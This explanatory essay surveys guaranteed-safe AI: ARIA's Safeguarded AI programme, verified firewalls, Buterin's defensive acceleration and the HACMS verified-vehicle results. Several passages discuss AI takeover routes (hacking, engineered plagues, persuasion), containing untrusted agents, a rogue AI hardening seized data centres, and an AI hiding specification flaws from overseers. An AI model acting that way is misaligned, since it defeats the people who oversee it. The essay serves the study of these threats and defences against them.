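In *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme thesis, Ammann gave up the plan to win over the world's AI developers. Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had "become less likely", so the programme would focus on societal resilience, the ability of institutions and infrastructure to withstand attacks and failures.

The programme's areas changed with its aim. Scaffolding became tooling and kept the label TA1. Applications moved from TA3 to TA2 because the machine-learning area was gone. Tooling has four parts: a theory of how to describe systems, infrastructure for storing and checking those descriptions, ways for people and AI to work on them together, and research on who should decide what counts as safe.

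The theory part aims to create a common language for models that engineers now write in incompatible languages. A single model of a power grid may need differential equations for the current, probabilities for the weather and a neural network for the controller. Ammann compares this ambition to the relational model of 1970, the idea behind most of today's databases.

### A certificate that covers the whole future

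The thesis describes neural certificates as particularly promising. A certificate is a mathematical object whose existence implies that a system behaves as required. It is hard to find but much easier to check. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which engineers use to show that a system settles into a stable state.

Suppose a controller has to keep two linked voltages in the village grid on target, and *x* and *y* are the two errors. Each second, the new *x* equals the old *y*, and the new *y* equals minus half the old *x*. Starting from (0, 4), the errors go to (4, 0), (0, −2), (−2, 0) and (0, 1). Someone watching only *x* would see it jump from 0 to 4 in the first second and might think the controller had failed.

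The function *V* = *x*² + 2*y*² shows that it hasn't. One second later, its value is:

*y*² + 2 × (*x*/2)² = *y*² + *x*²/2 = *V*/2

So *V* halves every second, whatever the starting errors, and both errors shrink toward zero. *V* also limits how large the errors can get along the way. From (0, 4), *V* starts at 32 and only falls. Since *x*² is never larger than *V*, the first error never exceeds √32, or about 5.7. One line of algebra proves this for all future time, which no simulation could do.

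Not every function works. The value of *x*² + 5*y*², for example, rises from 4 to 5 when the errors go from (2, 0) to (0, −1), so that function cannot be used for the proof. An engineer can find a good function by hand for two errors and a simple rule, but not for a national grid controlled by a neural network. An AI therefore trains a second network to serve as *V*, while a verifier searches for states where *V* does not fall. Each counterexample goes back into the training until the verifier can prove that none remain.

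Similar certificates exist for systems that involve chance, using a quantity that is never negative and never rises on average. If this quantity starts at 1 and is at least 100 in every blackout state, the probability of ever reaching a blackout is at most 1%. The village's residents set the same limit for a single plan, but this certificate would cover the entire time the controller is in use.

Verifying a neural certificate has the usual difficulties of verifying networks. The verifier has to show that *V* falls from every possible state, and its bounds loosen as the network gets deeper. The task is still easier than verifying long-run behaviour directly, because the verifier only has to check one step ahead, and a mathematical argument extends the result to all later steps.

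### A database that checks proofs

Thousands of AI agents may work on one model at the same time, and Ammann wants a database that can keep their work consistent. Today's tools for combining changes mostly compare text. Suppose a larger village has a generator that supplies 25 kWh an hour, and demand can reach 20. One agent adds a water pump and another adds a cold store, each using 5 kWh an hour. Either addition is safe alone, but together they raise demand to 30 kWh an hour, more than the generator can supply. A text comparison would accept both because they change different lines.

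The planned database would prevent this with "proof-aware writes". It could require a proof with each change, in this case that demand stays within supply, and it would reject the combination and report which rule it breaks. It would recheck only what a change affects. Each agent would work on its own copy, so none would have to wait for the others, and the database would record failed attempts as well as successful ones.

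### What people still have to check

If machines check all the proofs, the remaining errors will be in the specifications and assumptions. Ammann therefore wants tools that help people audit these by finding edge cases, counterexamples and unstated assumptions. Such a tool might have found the village's plan to restore power for one second in every sixty, and somebody from the clinic would have objected.

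It is less clear how well this scales. Ammann's goal is for a small team to supervise a much larger fleet of agents, so people will see only what the software selects for them. If an AI makes the selection, it can hide a flaw in a specification by leaving it out, and no proof checker would detect this. The thesis lists a related open question, whether it is safe to assume that leading models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".

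A proof also has to convince outsiders, such as a regulator, even if the seller doesn't want to reveal the code. Ammann looks to zero-knowledge proofs for this, as Omohundro did in 2014. Another question in the thesis, which more computing power won't settle, is how people with different attitudes to risk should agree on a specification.

### The verified firewall

Dalrymple had named cybersecurity as the next target in the November 2025 interview. His leading candidate was a formally verified firewall, a device that controls what passes between a computer and a network. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent commands over dedicated wires, but many now use the internet. A pair of verified firewalls, one at each end of a connection, could make the connection work much like a private wire. Engineers might prove, for example, that the firewall at a substation passes on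 a message only if it carries a valid signature from the control room.

Such a device is small, and a utility could install it in front of old equipment that nobody will ever verify. But it would pass on a signed command from an intruder who had broken into the control room, and its proof would rely on the signature scheme staying secure.

ARIA turned the general idea into a £20 million call for proposals in May 2026. The call, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), lists network perimeters, the software that runs AI models, and proof checkers among its targets. Ammann promoted it in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, which compares the task to the work that prevented computer failures in the year 2000. Ammann argued that finding and patching bugs one at a time helps attackers as well as defenders, because AI finds bugs for attackers too and defenders need time to install each fix.

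ARIA argues that attackers don't have a permanent advantage in "pure cyber", its term for attacks that consist only of sending bits to a machine. Such attacks drive a program into a state that its designers never intended. If engineers prove that the program can't leave its intended states, "there is nothing left for the attacker to find". ARIA wants to extend the proofs downwards from source code to compiled code and eventually to chips, because an attacker can otherwise work beneath the verified layer, as Thompson did with his compiler.

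This definition excludes phishing, badly configured systems, tampering by suppliers and physical side channels. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. Even perfect proofs would save less than that, because some attackers who could no longer exploit a bug would trick an employee instead.

Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs*, raised a more basic doubt about such hopes, though the essay is not about ARIA. Saxe argued that specifications never perfectly capture what people want from a program, and that nobody can verify the whole of a modern system because it depends on other organisations that don't share their code. The second problem matters less for a firewall, which has a narrow job and a clear boundary, than for a hospital's record system, but the first applies to both.

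ARIA concedes that specifications may be incomplete, so it pays people to attack the results. In each eight-week cycle set out in the call, teams spend six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent red team spends a week trying to break it, and everyone uses the last week to review the results and choose the next target. Each team has two to four people and may spend up to about £200,000 on computing per cycle. Over 15 months that could total £1.6 million, or roughly half of a typical award, which suggests that ARIA expects AI to do much of the work.

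### What the money has produced

The original work on applications got as far as preparation. University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced in April that nine teams would take part. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains. It built a library and mathematical models of their processes, and is now working with companies to build and test AI tools. The interview count is the most concrete result on ARIA's main page, which reports no gatekeeper in production.

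Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists £14.2 million for the software platform and its interfaces, to be shared by three to six teams. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists at least 18 theory projects, at least seven of which have closed. The theory projects should together produce a dissertation-length definition of the common modelling language. Ammann's reading list includes an April 2026 paper on combining Lyapunov functions by Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who both lead funded projects. Engineers need such methods to certify a large system part by part.

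The original call for the cybersecurity work planned for three to six teams of builders, but ARIA is now funding eight projects with £22 million. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Projects were scheduled to start on 1 September 2026, so the first eight-week cycle would have ended in late October. Further teams can still apply, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives 31 October as a cut-off for awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million each.

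### Retreat or return?

The programme has retreated from its 2024 aim of constraining AI. Of the three objections Dalrymple set out to answer, only the one about writing specifications still has a large team working on it directly. ARIA cancelled the work on whether verifiable AI could compete, which had not begun in earnest, and stopped the work on physical applications after the first phase. ARIA's reasons had to do with the pace of AI and not with failed experiments, so neither decision is evidence that guaranteed safe AI can't be built, though the programme has not shown that it can be.

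ARIA's reasons for the shift are fairly strong. The gatekeeper plan depended on rival developers trusting each other, as in the stag hunt, whereas a water company that installs a verified firewall is safer even if every AI developer keeps racing. Such defences also work against people who use openly available models, whom no gatekeeper would stop.

Hardening was already an aim in the 2024 thesis, which listed defence against rogue AI as one eventual use of guaranteed systems and said that the programme should build up "large-scale civilisational resilience". Resilience was then expected to follow from the gatekeepers, but under the 2026 thesis the programme pursues it without needing gatekeepers first.

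The documented source of Safeguarded AI's turn to cybersecurity is HACMS, a DARPA programme that built verified software for vehicles. Dalrymple and Ammann both cite it, and Kathleen Fisher, who led it, is now ARIA's chief executive. The programme now also looks much like Omohundro's plan to use early, limited AI to rebuild insecure infrastructure, but of Omohundro's work, both theses cite only the 2024 paper he co-wrote.

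The programme still includes work on constraining AI. A container that an AI agent provably can't escape limits the agent whatever its goals are, much like the loop around Omohundro's chess program. The 2026 thesis also keeps the runtime monitor and the backup controller, and Ammann plans to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. There is little time for that, since the programme ends in December 2027. In May 2026, Ammann had not yet decided whether to open another call for applications before then.

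## Defensive acceleration: the argument for building defences first

ARIA turned to hardening partly because it no longer expected rival AI developers to agree on limits. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, had argued since 2023 for building defences first, but for a different reason. He distrusts any plan that gives great power to a small group, whether a company, a government or an international body, and relies on that group to use it wisely.

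Buterin (2023) proposed defensive acceleration (d/acc), the policy of speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack, preferably without concentrating power. He published the proposal, *My techno-optimism*, a month after the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto calling for renewed enthusiasm about technology. The "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or "differential", which here means speeding up some technologies more than others.

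### Between full speed and a pause

Buterin shares some of the enthusiasm of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants to speed up technological progress in general. He thinks delaying progress by even ten years does great harm, and points to a century of rising life expectancy. But he makes an exception for AI, which he regards as a new kind of mind that could overtake people. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) describes Buterin's essay as combining ideas that people often think conflict.

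Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, a follow-up essay, explained the position by taking away one part at a time:

- Without the emphasis on defence, what remains is a decentralised e/acc. If attacking is easy, people then face a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody who offers protection and stays in charge for good.
- Without decentralisation, safety may come to mean total control. He quotes a scenario, from Nick Bostrom, in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" that continuously uploads video and audio for machines to interpret.
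- Without acceleration, people lose the benefits of technology, and whoever cheats gets ahead.

A pause tells AI developers to stop, whereas d/acc offers them something else to build. Buterin thought this would make it easier to accept.

The idea of choosing the order in which technologies arrive predates d/acc. In 2002 Bostrom recommended differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. Buterin tells effective altruists that d/acc is a rebranding of this idea with more weight on liberal and democratic values. A world government that suppressed dangerous research and vaccinated everybody could satisfy Bostrom's principle but would violate Buterin's. Buterin's 2023 essay also did little to address slowing down dangerous technologies, as he later admitted.

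### Four kinds of defence

Buterin divides defence into the world of atoms and the world of bits. He subdivides the first by scale, into large physical systems and biology, and the second by whether reasonable people can easily agree on who the attacker is.

Physical defence includes anything that helps people manage when supply chains break. He expects these breakdowns to cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war. One of his examples is Starlink, the satellite internet service that helped keep Ukraine online during Russia's invasion. It is a good defence, though a poor example of decentralisation because a single company controls it.

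For biological defence, Buterin imagines an outbreak in 2042. Buildings filter their air, and pocket testers beep when they detect the virus. About 60% of people put on a mask when that happens and stay at home if they test positive, which is enough to end the outbreak without forcing the other 40% to do anything. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each case would infect three people without any protection, filters cut this to two, and the careful 60% prevent 90% of the infections they would otherwise pass on. Each case then infects 2 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.92 others, so the outbreak shrinks. Without filters, each case would infect 1.38 others, and the outbreak would grow.

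Cyber defence deals with attacks that everybody agrees are wrong, such as emptying somebody's digital wallet, though the attacker's identity may be unknown. Buterin favours zero-knowledge proofs here. A citizen could use the digital signature in their passport to prove that it comes from a given country without revealing who they are. A website could then limit each person to one vote or one account without collecting names.

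Information defence covers disputes in which people disagree about who is misleading whom. On the social network X, Community Notes attaches corrections to posts and favours notes that users across the political spectrum find helpful. Suppose 80% of raters lean one way. A note approved by 90% of them and 20% of the others has 76% support overall, so it would win a simple vote against a note approved by 65% of each side. A system that favours agreement across the divide would rank the second note higher.

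Formal verification is absent from the 2023 essay, whose list of cyber defences includes secure chips, hardened operating systems and alternatives to passwords, but it appears in the 2025 essay. In the 2042 story, AI assistants check formal proofs that the privacy tools work before their owners share any health data. Buterin also says that Ethereum and society at large share an interest in formal verification, because the methods that protect a wallet can protect other software from attack, including by a superintelligent AI. According to The Block's *It's really not just a blockchain anymore* (2026), he has since made it one of three main themes of Ethereum's development after an upgrade planned for 2027.

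### What has to be true

The case for d/acc depends on four premises:

1. Some technologies help defenders more than attackers.
2. People can tell in advance which ones they are.
3. Funding can bring these technologies into use before the attacks they are meant to stop.
4. Many separate defenders can provide enough protection without a central authority that would itself be dangerous.

The consequences for the policy depend on which of these fails. Without the second, for example, a fund for defences may pay for weapons, and without the fourth, the defences may work but leave people with a ruler they can't remove.

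### When more spending helps the defender

Buterin's favourite evidence that defence can be easier than attack is Switzerland, whose mountains helped it survive among stronger neighbours despite a weak central government. He also notes that hackers who broke into cryptocurrency owners' wallets could take hundreds of billions of dollars, yet most of it has gone unstolen for over a decade. The cryptocurrency example is closer to the problem of defending against AI, but it shows only that the defences were good enough against the thieves of that decade.

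The offence-defence balance is the relative cost of attacking successfully and of preventing the attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that it can change even if no new technology appears. They start with a function F(*A*, *D*), the success an attacker can expect after investing *A* against a defender who has invested *D*. For a chosen level of success *S*\*, they measure the balance as:

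*R*(*D*) = *D* / (the smallest *A* for which F(*A*, *D*) = *S*\*)

A larger *R* means an easier attack. If an attacker needs $3 million to overcome defences worth $1 million, *R* is one third. Doubling the defences to $2 million need not double the attacker's cost to $6 million, although an older definition implied that it would. For example, a wall along half a border is nearly useless because an army can go around it, so extending it along the whole border doubles its cost but makes it far more than twice as hard to overcome. Germany exploited such a gap in 1940, because France's Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border.

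In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models of invasions and software attacks, the attacker gains when both sides increase their spending from a low level, because it finds more of the gaps in the defence. At a high enough level, the defender has covered almost all of the gaps, and further spending favours defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

A simplified example shows how thorough the defender may have to be. Suppose a program has 100 bugs, and the attacker and the defender search independently, each with the same chance of finding any given bug. The defender fixes every bug it finds, so the attacker can use only those the defender missed.

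| Chance that each side finds a given bug | Average number of bugs open to attack | Chance that at least one is open |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | 99.99% |
| 50% | 25 | almost 100% |
| 90% | 9 | 99.99% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

If better AI tools raised both sides from 1% to 50%, the program would become much less safe. Raising them from 50% to 90% would remove most of the openings but make little difference to an attacker who needs only one. The benefit to the defender is clear only near the bottom of the table. A War on the Rocks article on the same theory describes the end point, at which the defender has found every vulnerability and left nothing to exploit.

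Real software may never reach that point, since programmers keep adding new code and owners are slow to install fixes. If defenders in the example fixed only four out of every five bugs they found, about 20 would still be open in the last row. Measurements are needed to show how this has worked out in practice.

So an AI that finds bugs can favour attackers at first and defenders later. This shift makes it harder to apply the premise that some technologies favour defence. It is also a good reason to value formal verification, because it gives defenders the later advantage straight away for the code and attacks that a proof covers, without their having to find the bugs one by one.

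The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it is unlikely in missile defence but possible in defence against drone swarms. Some people doubt that the overall balance between offence and defence changes much, because deaths in war show no clear long-run trend. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* replies that deaths do not measure the balance, since they may be low because attacks fail or because everyone is too frightened to attack.

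Not every step towards defence makes people better off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when attackers have a moderate one, because deterrence is then expensive and any wars are large. When attackers have a great advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and cheaper. In this model, a defence programme that only reduced the attackers' advantage from great to moderate could leave both states worse off. The result applies less well to a terrorist or a rogue AI, which may not respond to deterrence.

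### The attacker can buy it too

Buterin accepts that classifying technologies as offensive or defensive will always be imperfect. Nuclear weapons favour attack while nuclear power is roughly neutral, and a technology's role can change over time. He compares the idea of defence to that of freedom, which is still useful even though people disagree about what counts as free.

The comparison is fair for clear cases. One way to find them is to ask what an attacker would gain from having the same technology. Someone who wants to spread a virus gains very little from an air filter, but a thief gains a great deal from a program that finds bugs in banks' software. Faster methods for designing and making vaccines fall in between, since some of the knowledge could also help someone make a pathogen.

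Even a purely defensive technology can support an attack. A country that can stop every incoming missile can strike first without fearing retaliation. Similarly, a hardened operating system protects whoever runs it. If a harmful AI took over a data centre and moved it to verified software, people trying to retake the machines would find no bugs to exploit. Omohundro expected systems under threat to harden themselves in this way.

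In the 2025 essay, Buterin asks for tools that keep people safe "without assuming that 'the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge'". Filters, verified firewalls and stockpiled masks come close to meeting this demanding standard, but brain-computer interfaces, which he also wants to develop, do not. He admits that these interfaces could read and write people's thoughts, and he proposes that an open-source movement focused on security lead their development. That would make abuses easier to detect, but it would still matter who controls the device.

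### Who pays for a shield that protects everyone

A clean-air system in one office helps everyone its workers meet, even though those people pay nothing for it. Markets therefore tend to supply too little defence of this kind. Buterin argues that deliberate effort can correct this, and cites the recovery of the ozone layer, falling air pollution and the long public campaign that made solar panels cheap.

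These cases, including the treaty to protect the ozone layer, show that people can steer technology, but in each of them the damage built up slowly and nobody was working against the solution. A fund for defences has to keep ahead of attackers who see what it has paid for and try something else. It also has to succeed before the first disaster if people couldn't recover from that disaster.

Some defences can pay for themselves. In 2025 Buterin added a second aim, "thrive", to the original one of surviving. Solar panels and batteries keep a house running after an attack on the grid, but most owners buy them for cheap electricity. The village with the solar panels, battery and backup generator would be well protected against such an attack even if its residents knew nothing about d/acc.

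For the rest, he has worked on ways to fund public goods without a central planner. In quadratic funding, a pool of money tops up small donations so that each project's total is proportional to:

(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

where *c*₁ to *c*ₙ are the individual donations. If 100 people give $1 each, the formula gives 10,000. If one person gives $100, it gives only 100. Broad support therefore counts for far more than one rich donor.

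The formula does not distinguish defensive projects from offensive ones. Buterin points out that a fully neutral version would fund both sides of a war. When he advised one such scheme to let people pay to reduce a project's funding, many of them hated it. The method also became a popularity contest, which is a problem for defences that nobody sees, such as a small piece of code that thousands of programs depend on.

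His later proposal, deep funding, asks jurors narrower questions. A juror might judge whether an encryption library or a user interface contributed more to a secure wallet, and by how much. AI models compete to fill in the thousands of comparisons that jurors have no time for, and the mechanism combines the models that best match the jurors' answers. This could direct money to obscure components, but somebody must still decide that the fund should pay for secure wallets rather than faster drones.

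### Whether the centre is the danger

Buterin ran nine online polls asking whether people would prefer a single body to develop highly advanced AI with a ten-year head start or everybody to wait ten years. He varied the platform and the body. A majority preferred the delay in all nine polls, and by at least two to one in seven. The polls were small and anyone who followed him could vote, so they are weak evidence of public opinion. The results also support a pause at least as well as they support d/acc.

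His better evidence comes from the Covid pandemic, when, he argues, central authorities were part of the problem. The World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and major governments had funded the kind of research that may have caused the pandemic, he points out. A plan that depends on central authorities has no backup if they are the source of the danger.

*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc*, a forum post, raises a more basic objection. A large group can build everything a small group can and more, so nothing guarantees that small groups can make the most advanced defences themselves. Anyone can put a solar panel on a roof, but making one takes a long supply chain. If the manufacturer stopped selling panels, existing owners would still have electricity, but nobody else could buy a panel. Decentralised use therefore delays the effects of the manufacturer's power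 without removing that power, which may be enough if people have time to find another supplier.

By late 2026 the same disagreement had reached the AI companies. In November, *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) attacked a strategy that the writer Scott Alexander had defended as "Plan C". As Buterin describes it, companies that take safety seriously race to get as far ahead as they can, then pause at the critical point, work on making their AI safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up.

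Buterin objects that every competitor can believe it is the responsible one. If three companies follow Plan C, all three speed up and none gains the lead the plan requires. He borrows Alexander's distinction between symmetric weapons, such as violence, which work equally well for anyone, and asymmetric weapons, such as logical argument, which work better for people who are right. A race for the most powerful AI is symmetric, while a defence that protects every user equally is much less so.

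Buterin claimed only medium confidence in all this. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that his alternatives include wider defensive capacity and broader access to AI models whose weights are public. These two aims conflict, because open weights prevent a few companies from controlling the technology but also let an attacker remove a model's safeguards. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how good the defences already are, so it is easier to justify in ten years' time than now.

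### An attacker that thinks a thousand times faster

Buterin admitted in 2023 that his four kinds of defence did not deal with superintelligent AI. He wrote that somebody would eventually build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people, and that no group of people using tools by hand could hold out against it.

Some defences would still work. A correct proof stays correct however intelligent the attacker is, and a filter catches a virus regardless of who designed it. But an attacker who meets a good filter can look for a pathogen that spreads through food. The 2025 essay matches three ways an AI might take over with defences: hacking with cyber defence, an engineered plague with biological defence, and persuasion with information defence. Like the village's list of things its residents might do, this list doesn't address any method it omits.

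Persuasion looks like the weakest point. Buterin asks the reader to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old, and suspects that most adults could talk the child into signing a paper that frees them. Community Notes can correct false statements made in public, so it doesn't protect people from being persuaded in private with true ones.

Cryptography may also be less secure than the 2023 essay assumed. Ishtiaque (2026) reported in October, in *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*, that Buterin now sees advances in AI as a threat to the cryptography that protects digital money and private messages.

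One common proposal is to have many powerful AI systems keep each other in check. Buterin doubts that such a balance would last, based on his experience with Ethereum. Ethereum is safer if no single program runs most of the network, and it took a deliberate campaign to reduce the leading program's share from over 70% to under 45%. An AI that improves itself could pull ahead much faster than such a campaign could respond.

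His own long-term answer is for people to merge with AI, first through tools that keep a person involved at each step, then through brain-computer interfaces, and perhaps eventually by running human minds on computers. This is the most speculative part of his programme. It would also take the longest, so it is a poor answer to critics who expect superintelligence soon.

Those critics made the objection that Buterin found most compelling. They argue that people could build all these defences with fifty years to prepare, but that if AGI is three years away and superintelligence three years after that, speeding up the good technologies isn't enough, and governments must also slow down the dangerous ones. The objection has become stronger since Buterin first answered it. By November 2026 he could write that AI had gone from chatbots to proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime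 numbers, in two years.

### Liability for the owner of the hacked machine

Buterin responded to the critics by proposing two fallback measures. He is wary of detailed AI laws because they become outdated. For example, a 2024 California bill applied to models that cost over $100 million to train, and soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million. He also expects governments to exempt their armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of a disaster.

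His first measure is therefore legal liability, which doesn't depend on how anybody builds AI. It could fall on users, on companies that offer AI as a service, or on developers. He also suggests holding liable the owner of any equipment that an AI takes over to cause a catastrophe.

Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance each year of taking over a water company's control system. A takeover would cost the company $1 million and its customers $50 million. The company's own expected loss is $10,000 a year, so it won't buy a defence that costs $100,000 a year. If the law makes it pay for its customers' losses as well, its expected loss rises to $510,000 a year, so the defence is worth buying, and nobody has to tell the company which defence to choose.

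If the company is worth only $5 million, however, it can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is at most $50,000 and it will take the risk. Compulsory insurance could help here, but no form of liability deters anyone from risking a disaster that no courts would survive.

### Three signatures a week

The second measure is for use if liability is not enough. Buterin wants the world to be able to cut its available computing power by about 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He describes one way to do it:

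1. Manufacturers put a secure chip in industrial AI hardware but not in consumer devices.
2. Each week the chip needs new digital signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them unconnected to any military.
3. The signatures are the same for every machine, so nobody can authorise one machine without authorising all of them.
4. If any of the three bodies stops signing, all the hardware stops.

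The third step is the most important, because a government could not pause its rivals and exempt its own army. The drawback is that any one of the three bodies can stop the world's AI hardware, on purpose or by accident, because all three signatures are required. If each body had an independent 1% chance of failing to sign in a given week, there would be a 79% chance of at least one unplanned stop in a year. Requiring only two of the three signatures would cut that chance to about 1.5%, but no single body could then call a pause.

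One critic called the idea naive, arguing that nobody would enforce it by military means. According to Coinlive, Buterin agreed that it would be very hard, but replied that the same is true of almost every proposal for dealing with strong AI. His reply is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the idea is possible, since the other proposals may be impossible too.

Buterin calls both measures temporary. He assumes that whatever a supercomputer can do now, a laptop will probably be able to do in five years, so a pause only gives people time to build defences. He believes a year of work under emergency conditions could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work, but offers no evidence for that figure.

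### How close this is to Omohundro

Buterin and Omohundro both expect a capable AI to seek resources and protect itself, and both want to harden infrastructure in advance, using formal verification and cryptography. Omohundro also wrote about Buterin's field in a short 2014 article, *Cryptocurrencies, Smart Contracts, and Artificial Intelligence*. He suggested that cryptocurrencies and smart contracts could provide an infrastructure for making AI systems follow legal and safety rules.

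For example, the operator of a delivery drone could lock a deposit in a smart contract that pays the deposit to the city if the drone leaves its permitted area. No official has to prosecute anyone, and the operator can't refuse to pay. But the contract relies entirely on data from the drone's location sensor, so its guarantee is no more reliable than the sensor.

Neither of Buterin's two d/acc essays names Omohundro. Buterin presents the argument about resources and self-protection using Bostrom's term for it, instrumental convergence, which was common knowledge in the field by 2023. He thanks Nate Soares, who had helped turn part of that argument into theorems, for comments on a draft. Omohundro's warning could have reached Buterin this way, but the remedies could not have.

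Smart contracts are no better as evidence, because the computer scientist Nick Szabo had described them in the 1990s and Buterin published his design for Ethereum in late 2013, before Omohundro's article. The signature scheme resembles the token-dependent chips in Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 paper, but they credit that idea to Anthony Aguirre. These writings suggest that Omohundro and Buterin arrived at similar ideas independently. Buterin's one documented link to the history of guaranteed safe AI is through a different branch, Dalrymple and Drexler's Open Agency Architecture, which his 2023 essay recommends.

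Omohundro and Buterin differ most about how to deal with attackers. Omohundro wanted to detect harmful systems early and have enforcers strong enough to defeat them, and he accepted that this pointed towards surveillance. Buterin hopes that good defences will remove much of the need to pursue attackers. He argues that the more secure the internet is, the less anyone needs to invade people's privacy to go after individual hackers.

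Building defences first works when an attack can fail harmlessly. A firewall can block a million forged commands even if nobody knows who sent them. The strategy works less well against an attacker who can keep trying, since the defence has to succeed every time, and not at all if the target has no defence. Omohundro's approach is stronger in those cases because it removes the attacker, but it requires somebody to control the enforcers.

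In practice the two positions are fairly close. Omohundro was also wary of a single controlling system and wanted many limited ones. Buterin's pause would need worldwide inspections and three international bodies with enormous power, but they could use it only to stop everyone at once, and he seems to accept central authority on that condition. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) also lists international oversight among his latest proposals.

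### Who has taken it up

The clearest funding for defensive acceleration comes from organisations close to Buterin, and some of it predates the term. Buterin describes two of these organisations, CryptoRelief and Balvi, which began with a windfall of Shiba Inu cryptocurrency in 2021. CryptoRelief has been building up medical research in India. Balvi funds air filtering, vaccines, early detection of epidemics and research on ultraviolet light that kills airborne germs, and it requires every project to be open source.

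In November 2024 Ethereum's developer conference devoted a day to d/acc. *The d/acc Vision* (Buterin, 2024) lists the day's subjects, which ranged from biological defence to neurotechnology. Buterin wrote afterwards that people from very different fields had taken a real interest in each other's work. Outside Buterin's circle, the start-up investor Entrepreneur First has run a programme called def/acc for founders of defensive companies. The careers charity 80,000 Hours directed listeners of its interview with Buterin to that programme.

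Adoption of the decentralised part has been slower. In January 2025 Buterin noted that the leading projects in most of his subject areas, including vaccines and brain-computer interfaces, were still proprietary. ARIA's funding for verified software also fits the definition of d/acc fairly well, but the work has a different origin and the money comes from a government.

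## What verified software and AI-assisted repair have achieved

Omohundro's hardening and Buterin's defensive acceleration both depend on defenders being able to make software much harder to attack, at a price they can afford. The best test of whether this is possible, regardless of price, is HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), the DARPA programme that prompted ARIA's turn to cybersecurity. DARPA let professional attackers break into several vehicles, had researchers rebuild the software with proofs, and then let the attackers try again.

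### Attacking a drone from the inside

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) concentrates on two aircraft: a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. The programme also covered cars. At the start, a red team of attackers had six weeks with the vehicles, their documentation and their source code, and found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control themselves.

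The researchers then replaced much of the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of new code and proved three properties of the whole system. It is memory safe, which rules out a large family of attacks that make a program read or write memory it shouldn't. It drops any message that is malformed or lacks valid authentication. Every valid message the aircraft receives eventually reaches the motor controller. The red team had another six weeks, again with all the code and design documents, and could not break in by radio.

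For the next, much harder test, the researchers added an ordinary Linux system running a camera application, because real vehicles contain software that nobody will ever verify. The verified kernel seL4 kept Linux in a separate partition of the computer. This time the red team started inside that partition, with administrator rights and permission to run any code. After six weeks they had not escaped from it or disturbed the flight of either aircraft. They also attacked from inside the quadcopter's computer while it was in the air, which destroyed the camera application but left the flight controls working normally. The safety pilot on the Little Bird noticed no difference in how it handled.

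A partition like this could also contain an untrusted AI agent. In the last phase, the researchers gave the Little Bird a verified monitor that overrides its other software if the aircraft is about to leave a permitted area. Malware loaded by a maintenance worker or preinstalled on a camera could not take the aircraft outside that area.

Comparing the same vehicles before and after provides better evidence than most security claims have. However, the evidence comes from people who worked on or managed the programme, and the attackers were humans who had six weeks. A current AI system could search for far longer, but it could find only flaws that the proofs don't cover.

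### What the proofs left out, and what they cost

HACMS assumed that the hardware worked correctly and that attackers had no physical access to it. The proofs also did not cover jamming, because the guarantee about messages applied only once a message arrived. An attacker with stolen credentials could still send commands, but only from the small set that the aircraft accepted.

Research on compilers shows how much a proof's assumptions matter. Fisher and colleagues report that John Regehr's Csmith tool tested C compilers on random programs and found 325 bugs. Some were in CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, but they were in an unverified front end and in the model of the hardware, both of which the proof assumed to be correct. The proof did cover the middle of the compiler, and six processor-years of testing found none of the errors there that had turned up in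 every other compiler.

Fisher and colleagues give costs in working time, not money:

| System | Size | Effort | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | 10,000 lines of code, 480,000 lines of proof | 13 person-years | About 10% slower than an unverified kernel at passing messages |
| CompCert compiler | 42,000 lines, including proof | 3 person-years | Its programs run 12% slower than those from a standard compiler at a common setting |
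| certiKOS hypervisor | 2,000 lines of code, 18,500 lines of proof | 1 person-year | Less than twice as slow on most tests |
| Quark web browser | 5,500 lines, including proof | 6 person-months | 24% slower on ten popular websites |

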